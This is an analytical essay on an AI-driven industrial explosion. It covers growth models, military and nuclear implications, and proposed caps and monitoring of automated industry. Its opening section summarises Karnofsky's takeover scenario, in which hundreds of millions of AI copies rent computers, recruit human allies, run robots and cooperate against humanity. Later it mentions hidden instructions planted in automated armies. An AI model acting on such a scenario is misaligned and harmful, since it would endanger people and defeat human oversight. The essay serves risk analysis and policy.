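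Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes) that AI systems could defeat humanity without being cleverer than people. Training a powerful AI system takes far more computing than running it, so the computers that trained the first human-level AI could then run many copies of it. Using a colleague's estimates for a system developed around 2036, he calculates that they could run several hundred million copies for a year. That would be more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent computers to run more copies, which might bring their number into the billions. Karnofsky thinks a group that large and skilled would probably win if it worked together against humanity.

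He answers three objections. AI systems would lack bodies, but they could operate robots and military equipment remotely or recruit human allies. Rival companies and governments would have their own AI systems, but these would not protect people if all the systems sided with one another. There would probably be warning signs, but revolutions have them too, and people can go from grumbling to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success.

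The essay deliberately assumes that AI systems would want to overthrow humanity and would cooperate, so it leaves out much of what people disagree about. The second reply depends mostly on the assumption of cooperation. The numbers are also less certain than they look. Running 300 million copies constantly would take about 120 gigawatts of servers, based on the computing figures Binder uses. People would notice power plants and data centres on that scale, and would still be running most of them.

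An industrial explosion would change this, because robots could maintain the power plants and automated factories could supply weapons. So Davidson and Hadshar warn in Forethought's note that fast industrial growth could bring a takeover sooner. Karnofsky's argument is therefore more convincing for a world that already has millions of robots than for one with only data centres.

### From factories to weapons

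Concentrated power could be dangerous even if AI systems did exactly what their owners wanted. Binder argues that military strength still depends on industry, so a country whose factories ran themselves could make more shells, drones and other weapons than any rival without such factories. Making and using these weapons would take fewer and fewer people, so even a small country could have far more firepower than a much more populous one.

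Arming would also become cheap. If a country's output doubled every year for three years, spending 5% of it on weapons would buy as much as spending 40% of the original output, roughly the share the United States devoted to its military at the peak of the Second World War. If the country kept doubling production every year and put a constant share into weapons, each year it would make about as many weapons as in all previous years together, so existing arsenals would soon be small by comparison.

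A country with a larger economy than its rival can still lose a war. China's economy was larger than Britain's when it lost the First Opium War in 1842, largely because Britain had better ships and guns. Davidson and MacAskill suggest on Forethought's podcast that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. Rich economies have taken roughly 30 years to double, so the claim may be that the leader would already have the technology its rival would otherwise reach a generation later. But an economy that doubled by copying existing factories, as in Binder's calculation, would have twice as many of the same machines, and would gain a technological lead only if it also used its larger industry for research.

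### A country that doubles every year

Suppose one country produces 25% of world output, about the American share of GDP, and starts doubling its output every year while the rest of the world grows 3%. After *t* years the ratio of its output to everyone else's is

(25 × 2^*t*) / (75 × 1.03^*t*)

After two years this is 100 to 80, which gives the country 56% of world output. After five years it is 800 to 87, or 90%. If the rest of the world then starts doubling every year too, the country keeps the share it has reached, so a two-year lead would leave it with about 56% permanently. The table shows this final share for different leads and growth rates.

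| Years before others follow | Output doubles every two years | Every year | Every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 39% | 56% |
| 2 | 39% | 56% | 83% |
| 3 | 46% | 71% | 95% |
| 5 | 62% | 90% | 99.7% |

How long the lead lasts matters more than the country's starting size. If its output doubled every year, a country that started with 5% of world output would reach 90% in about eight years, and one that started with 1% would take ten. A small country might run out of land before then. To reach 90% after ten years, it would have to produce about twelve times today's world output. If its energy use grew in proportion and came from solar panels yielding 40 watts per square metre, the panels would cover about 4% of the world's land, roughly two-thirds of the area of the United States.

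These figures assume that the leader is already growing at full speed, which overstates its early gains. In the simple model of the changeover described earlier, investing 13% of output in automated factories raises total output by only about a quarter in the first two years. If a rival follows the same path two years behind, the leader produces 1.7 times as much as the rival after four years and 2.3 times as much after six. The ratio eventually levels off at about 3.3, so most of the benefit of a head start would come years later.

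### Could one country outgrow all the others?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers growth that keeps getting faster. If a larger economy grows at a faster rate than a smaller one, an initial lead widens even when both countries have the same technology and begin at the same time. He uses the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output and *k* is the same for every country. If one country starts twice as large as another, it will have grown tenfold by the time the smaller one has grown 1.8-fold, and its lead will have gone from two to one to eleven to one. The equation gives infinite output soon afterwards, so it can only describe a limited period.

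It also treats each country as a closed economy. If the rest of the world traded freely, it would behave like a single economy three times the size of the United States, and would outgrow the United States. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc would need to start with more than half of world output. He thinks the United States could reach that share through a lead in AI. Britain's share of world GDP rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar increase would take the United States to about 70%. An eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's would take the American share from 25% to 73%, though the share itself can't rise eightfold. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

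Breaking off trade would be expensive, since no country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines that all countries lose two-thirds of their output for a while. An economy that doubled every year would need 19 months to recover, and one that doubled every week would need less than two weeks. He suggests that a leader might accept this loss, decouple gradually, or use the threat of a break to negotiate better terms. But recovery might take much longer than these growth rates imply if one missing product held everything up. For example, a country cut off from ASML would have to learn to make EUV machines before it could expand its most advanced chipmaking.

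Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Followers can copy what leaders had to discover, as Japan and China did. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An AI system built in the United States might direct German workers in a German factory to make robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. Davidson thinks the leader could probably still outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop others from copying it. He thinks the most likely route is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on chips.

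A reader of the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects copying to become much harder, because if AI systems did all the research inside a data centre, there would be no human researchers to poach and no human spies among the staff. The reader concludes that even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else unless it was attacked or placed under a very strong embargo. This is a good argument about leaks, but it doesn't address what rivals could learn from products that are sold. Davidson notes that anyone who bought a robot could take it apart, and robots would be of little economic use if their makers kept them all locked away.

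He also considers whether allies would fear setting a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners agreed to outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 might later do the same to the remaining 25. But shared ideology might hold the bloc together, and a single country's government could stop its own regions from breaking away. The leader could also use a temporary advantage to seize resources in space. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy, so whoever controlled the rest would be very hard to overtake.

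A single company would find all this much harder. In Davidson's example, a firm with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months to overtake the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. To do so, it would have to double its capital every month. At Binder's pace of roughly one doubling a year, the same growth would take almost nine years, and rivals or governments would almost certainly have stepped in by then. Davidson at first thought monthly doubling was unlikely so soon after AGI, but later added that it seemed more plausible if AI had already improved itself rapidly.

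### Nuclear weapons and the temptation to attack first

A rival with a few hundred nuclear weapons could still destroy the cities of a country with 90% of world output. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build superintelligence, argues that AI would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. It adds that the leading country would not necessarily gain such an advantage if AI spread gradually, as technology did in the Industrial Revolution.

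In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe fears that AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers or make a missile defence that lets nothing through. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that autonomous weapons might destroy a rival's command systems before the rival could order a launch.

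Mass production would matter most for missile defence. Suppose a rival launches 500 warheads and each interceptor has a 50% chance of stopping its target. With one interceptor per warhead, about 250 warheads get through. With ten per warhead, the expected number falls to about 0.5, and with twenty, to about 0.0005. An economy that doubled every year could soon afford twenty. But this assumes that interceptors fail independently, and a decoy that fooled one would probably fool the others. The rival could also deliver a bomb by ship. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could thwart such defences even if a superintelligence designed them.

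A slower country might struggle to keep its countermeasures up to date. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), even modest changes to American nuclear warheads typically take a decade. An economy that doubled every year would grow a thousandfold in that time. Much of the delay presumably comes from institutions and testing, so a frightened government could move faster, but it might not know which weakness to fix.

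Nuclear deterrence also leaves room for coercion short of nuclear war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) lists advanced drones, devices that disable electronics, and AI-enabled cyberweapons that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. These could give one country sweeping advantages over a rival whose nuclear weapons still worked. The rival would have to decide whether each loss was worth starting a nuclear war over.

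A country might attack a faster-growing rival before it fell too far behind. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites two precedents: Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The stronger country did not attack in either case, so the precedents are better evidence that countries are tempted to attack than that they are likely to do so. Davidson sets military intervention aside, which is probably the largest gap in his argument. The prospect of an attack could discourage a country from trying to outgrow the world, but it could also start a war. Rendall and colleagues point out that fear of a first strike, even if mistaken, can make governments quick to fire in a crisis.

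### Would authoritarian states grow faster?

Davidson and MacAskill suggest on Forethought's podcast that authoritarian countries might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and might win the race to industrial dominance after losing the race to AGI. One reason is that such governments can hold down consumption. In Binder's model with half-year construction delays, an economy that saves 70% of its output quadruples its electricity production two and a half years sooner than one that saves 30%. An authoritarian government could also override people who object to mines or power lines near their homes.

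Some historical evidence supports this. *Regimes and Industrialization*, a study covering most countries over 200 years, concludes that industrialisation is one of the few areas where autocracies may have a significant advantage. It argues that autocrats favour heavy industry because their supporters, security concerns and policy tools differ from those of democratic leaders.

The evidence on overall growth is less favourable to autocracies. Christopher Blattman and his colleagues studied 179 countries between 1960 and 2010. According to UChicago Harris' *Personalist penalty*, they found that autocracies with organised parties, legislatures or military constraints grew about as fast as democracies, while regimes built around one person grew more slowly. Both findings could be true, since a government can build steel mills quickly and waste much of what they produce. Neither study covers an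 economy that runs without workers. Democracies have also directed industry forcefully in wartime.

### Governments that don't need their citizens

Automation could concentrate power within countries too. Governments have always needed people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and Binder argues that this need has helped make governments accountable. Rulers with enough oil money can already ignore their people, and full automation "could make every state a petrostate". *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people might lose influence without a sudden takeover, makes a similar comparison. If AI systems ran a country's administration, courts and security forces, elections might continue, but the government would have less need to satisfy voters and would lose less by taking away their freedoms.

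Armed force is probably the most dangerous thing to automate. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that even a dictator needs supporters to run the state and put down uprisings. Those supporters can change sides. During the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Robots built to follow orders would not refuse. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that insiders could plant hidden instructions in an automated army, or hackers could seize it. A group outside government might also build a new army from scratch. An army could be automated well before the whole economy, since a government needs far fewer machines to control a capital city than to replace every worker in the country.

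Oil states also show that the outcome isn't fixed. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remains one, and several Gulf monarchies spend heavily on their citizens while giving them little say. Existing laws, courts and habits of voting could similarly survive automation for a long time, especially if many people owned shares in the machines. An economy ten times its present size could also provide everyone with as many goods as people have today using a tenth of its output. But citizens who could no longer strike, withhold taxes or refuse to fight would have few ways to insist on getting that share.

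## Where a danger threshold could be set

There is no widely accepted speed at which automated industry becomes dangerous. Economists' thresholds, such as Davidson's 30% a year, describe how unusual growth would be. Draft AI treaties limit AI systems rather than factories. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on developing AI with more than an agreed amount of computing power. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, defines superintelligence by what a system could plan and carry out.

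The most explicit limit on physical growth comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, which the project calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In a passage quoted in the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, countries keep AI-run industry inside monitored special economic zones and let production of robots and computing grow at most fourfold a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's head, gives a different cap of one doubling of the economy a year, according to the summary of his interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Both caps could apply at once, since robots would start as a tiny part of the economy and could grow faster than the total.

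Four other tests could be based on past growth records, how quickly governments act, industry's need for people, and its capacity to make weapons.

### Growth above any historical peak

The simplest alarm would go off when a whole economy grew faster than about 15% a year, roughly China's fastest growth since 1978. It would detect a general industrial explosion, but it would do so late. Suppose automated industry doubles every year while everything else stands still. The economy's growth over the next year then equals the automated share of output at the start of that year, so growth would reach 15% only once automated industry made up 15% of output. Two and a half years later, it would make up half. Measured GDP growth could reach the threshold even later, because automation would make manufactured goods cheaper.

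This test would miss an automated arms industry that was still a small part of a large economy. It would also miss a slow build-out that made human workers unnecessary.

Small economies would cross the growth threshold for ordinary reasons. Guyana's economy grew by more than 60% in 2022 because it was pumping more oil, and Shenzhen's grew by an average of over 20% a year for four decades. Applying the threshold only to large economies and ignoring recoveries from war or famine would remove most false alarms, though the American war economy of 1941–43 would still cross it.

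### Doubling faster than institutions can respond

Warning time is the time between automated industry becoming noticeable and its becoming dominant. If its share of output rises from *s*₀ to *s*₁ while the rest of the economy stands still, and it doubles every *T* years, then

warning time = *T* × log₂[ *s*₁(1 − *s*₀) / (*s*₀(1 − *s*₁)) ]

Going from 1% to 50% takes 6.6 doublings, because automated industry has to grow 99-fold to match the rest.

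| Doubling time | From 1% to 10% of output | From 1% to 50% of output |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years (China's peak pace) | 17 years | 33 years |
| 14 months | 4 years | 7.7 years |
| 1 year | 3.5 years | 6.6 years |
| 6 months | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 1 month | 3.5 months | 6.6 months |

If the rest of the economy grew 3% a year, the time to reach 50% would increase to 42 years at China's peak pace, but only to 6.9 years with yearly doubling.

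In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson observes that the shifts to farming and then to industry each took less than one doubling time of the economy before them. He estimates that the world economy now doubles in about 15 years, so if the pattern held, the next shift would take less than 15 years. The yearly-doubling estimate fits this pattern, though two earlier cases are only limited evidence.

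The next table compares these times with how long some past responses took. It assumes that each response begins when automated industry reaches 1% of output.

| Response | Time taken | Automated share by then, doubling yearly | Doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on ozone, first negotiating session to entry into force | 2 years | 4% | 14% |
| UN convention on certain conventional weapons, adoption to entry into force | 3 years | 7% | 39% |
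| Manhattan Project, army takeover to first nuclear test | 3 years | 7% | 39% |
| EU AI Act, proposal to entry into force | 3.3 years | 9% | 49% |
| American synthetic rubber industry, Second World War | 4 years | 14% | 72% |
| Modest change to an American nuclear warhead | 10 years | 91% | over 99% |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, start of formal talks to entry into force | 17 years | over 99% | over 99% |

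If governments want to finish responding before automated industry reaches 10% of total output, they have 3.5 doublings in which to do it. A four-year response is fast enough only if automated output doubles no faster than every 14 months, which is Binder's headline estimate. A response as slow as the Chemical Weapons Convention would be fast enough only if growth were no faster than China's at its peak. If automated output doubled every month, automated industry would take over nearly all production before any of the responses in the table was finished.

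Governments can act much faster when they already have the powers they need. The United States stopped making civilian cars within about two months of entering the Second World War. Passing legislation in advance would save time, and AI advisers might too. Kokotajlo expects advisers that think 100 times as fast as people to speed up social change by less than 100 times, because people would still have to absorb the advice. Competition could make governments slower to start acting. Sytsma (2025) warns in *Managing AI's Economic Future* that rivalry between the United States and China may spread AI through the economy before coherent policies exist.

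On its own, a test of doubling time would raise constant false alarms, because small industries often double quickly. Sales of robotic lawn mowers have recently grown by more than 300% a year, according to Denain and Rivière. Wartime tank production also soared, then fell sharply once the army stopped ordering. A better test would count only industries that make the machines they run on and have passed some minimum size, though it would still miss a slow build-out.

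### Industry that can run without people

Cotra's milestone, a self-sufficient AI population, would be reached once AI systems could survive human extinction, even if their factories doubled only every ten years. As a danger threshold, it would miss a takeover in which AI systems still used human workers, or a government that used obedient machines against its citizens. It could also raise a false alarm over a small, well-guarded industry that had no means of harming anyone.

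The bigger difficulty, as Cotra points out in Planned Obsolescence, is that the first crossing would be hard to notice, because nobody would hand AI research over to AI systems when they could barely manage it. The same applies to a power plant, since its owner has no reason to send all the staff home to test whether it can run without them.

In Cotra and Lee's debate, Cotra says that weaker milestones, such as the point where AI needs only a few thousand people, would matter more for policy. If AI needed 30 million people today, that number would have to halve every nine months to reach 3,000 within ten years. A government that tracked the number could tell years in advance whether her forecast was on course.

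### Arming faster than others can answer

A fourth test would compare how quickly one country's automated industry could make weapons with how quickly others could match it. If weapons output doubles every *T* years and rivals need *R* years to respond, output grows by a factor of 2^(*R*/*T*) in that time. If rivals needed four years, output would grow 16-fold if it doubled every year and 256-fold if it doubled every six months.

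This test could give warning while automated industry was still small, because an army needs only a small part of an economy. OpenAI notes in a paper on international security that long-run shifts in economic strength have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have, and this supports watching factories as well as arsenals. The test would miss cyberattacks and manipulation, which need few factories. It would also raise false alarms over any country with large car plants, since those plants could switch to making weapons even if no one intended them to. Governments would have to judge one another's plans, and during a crisis they would probably assume the worst.

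Of the four measures, the number of people still needed best indicates the risk of losing control of AI, and the arms comparison best indicates the risk of domination by one country. Doubling time determines how long people have to act on either risk. An automated industry that needs few people leaves time to correct mistakes if it doubles every ten years, but almost none if it doubles every month.

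### What could be measured

| Measure | Who follows it now | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Robots made, and how quickly output doubles | Industry bodies, research firms and Denain and Rivière | Counts of humanoids differ by a factor of two |
| People needed to keep AI running | No regular count | Supply chains cross many industries and countries |
| Share of factory building done by machines | No regular count | Builders would have to report hours worked |
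| AI's role in chip fabs and power plants | No regular count | Companies treat the details as secret |
| Prices of memory, gearboxes and machine tools | Traders and analysts | Ordinary shortages look the same |

One baseline for judging doubling times is the most recent doubling in the number of robots in the world, which took six years, according to Forethought's note.

Cotra's count of the people AI needs could start with how automated TSMC's fabs and the power industry already are. Construction could be easier to track. Building a large fab takes 30–40 million hours of human labor, so a fall to a few million would be a clear sign that machines had taken over most of the work. Lee would watch humanoid robots for early warning, while Cotra would track automation of any kind and how quickly robot hands improve.

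Official statistics are slow. Binder notes that the most detailed American input-output tables still describe 2017. If automated industry doubled every year, it could grow from 1% to half of output in less time than has passed since then. Prices might give the earliest signal, because they change daily and Binder expects a build-out to raise the prices of physical goods first. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* suggested memory chips as an example of such a price rise.

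Forecasting sites cover part of this. Denain and Rivière released a series of robotics questions with the forecasting platform Metaculus. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* is about a robot that can learn new tasks from video and costs under $20,000. Forecasters gave it a 74% chance in July 2026, up from 45% the previous October. The forecast for Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) was 3.47 million household humanoids sold before 2031, based on only 23 forecasters. Cheap household robots would show that mass production works, but they would be weak evidence that robots can run a steel mill.

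The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says AI's uncertain effects need constant monitoring and proposes metrics for investment, performance and adoption. It reports that many of these metrics are doubling every few months. They would give early notice of better AI, but counting the people each industry still needs would measure physical independence more directly.

### Permits, chips, gearboxes and staffing rules

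The cap in *AI 2040* works like a market for pollution permits. In 2032 the United States is allowed up to 80 million robots, and each needs a permit costing around $200,000. If each robot did the work of four people, as Binder assumes, 80 million would do about twice as much work as everyone now employed in the country. The cap therefore allows a huge transformation and is meant to slow what comes after it.

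By Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot that did $260,000 of work a year would pay for itself in under eleven months, even with a $200,000 permit. This supports the view in *Plan A by AI 2040* that the permit price looks too low. Buyers who expected several years of such earnings would bid up the price of permits, unless competition among robots had already cut the value of robot work.

Chips seem a convenient place to set a limit, because so few companies can make the best ones. According to the summary of Kokotajlo's interview, about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare. Verification hardware would initially cost a few billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre, according to the same summary.

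However, a limit on computing would do little to slow robots. The same plan allows the United States computing equal to 5 billion Nvidia H100 AI chips. At the central estimate Binder uses, 80 million robots would need at most about 80 million of those, or less than 2% of the total. A government that wanted to slow factories would have to limit them or the robots directly.

Precision gearboxes are the scarcest robot part, but they wouldn't be a good long-term control point because their makers could easily expand production. They would be more useful for checking compliance. Each humanoid needs dozens, so gearbox sales would show if a country was making far more robots than it claimed.

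A government could also forbid unattended factories and require people to do some essential part of the work. Reserving one in every 20 hours of work for people would limit output to about 20 times its starting level, and workers would keep some of the leverage that strikes give them. But companies would have a strong incentive to turn the reserved work into a formality, such as having a worker press a button at the AI's prompt.

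Proposals from AI companies have focused more on sharing the gains. OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper explores taxing automated labour to replace lost payroll-tax revenue for programmes such as Social Security, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Releases Policy Blueprint Urging Robot Taxes, a Public Wealth Fund*. A high enough tax would also slow the build-out, but no government or leading AI company appears to have proposed a limit on how fast automated industry may grow.

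### Would limits hold?

Binder doubts that anyone could stop an industrial explosion by law. If one American state banned the robots, builders would move next door. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if the two countries agreed on a ban, they would have to keep robots and AI out of every other country. Binder expects that some country would allow them, and as it grew richer, others would be more tempted to do the same.

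His argument is strong against a permanent ban but weaker against a high ceiling. A cap of one doubling a year would barely affect the economy he describes, which doubles every 14 months, so countries would give up little at first by accepting it. The cap would start to matter when better technology allowed output to double in less than a year. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers", and their plan offers governments most of the wealth they might otherwise cheat to get.

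Heavy industry is also hard to hide. Satellites can detect new mines, power plants and steelworks, and in Binder's model electricity takes about four years to double. Other countries would usually notice that a country had abandoned the agreement long before its industry gave it a decisive lead, so they could expand in response. Cheating on AI research could give a country an advantage much sooner. Other countries would have less time to respond to an industrial buildup as doubling times shortened, and inspectors would still struggle to tell a factory making drones for farmers from one making them for an army.

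According to the review of *AI 2040*, robot limits would probably be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, and there is no Schelling point for setting each country's share, meaning no obvious formula that each side would expect the other to accept. Population-based shares would favour China and India, while GDP-based shares would favour the United States. Kokotajlo proposes that the United States regulate itself first and then invite China to match it, since Chinese AI progress largely builds on American work. That reasoning doesn't apply well to factories, because China already installs more than half of the world's industrial robots.

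*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* also describes a precaution in case the agreement fails. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States in Mongolia, so that either side could destroy or seize the other's computing without attacking its homeland. Destroying the data centres would stop robots that depended on them, but not robots with their own chips, and the factories would remain. A country that had built more factories during the agreement would start the next race with an advantage.

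The plan estimates a 5–20% chance that it, or something like it, will happen. It predicts strong opposition from the leading AI companies and cites the START nuclear treaties, which fell apart after thirty years, as a reason not to count on a permanent pause. But thirty years would be an extremely long time for an economy that doubles every year. Even a ten-year pause would give governments longer to prepare than the 6.6 years in which unrestricted industry could grow from 1% to half of output.
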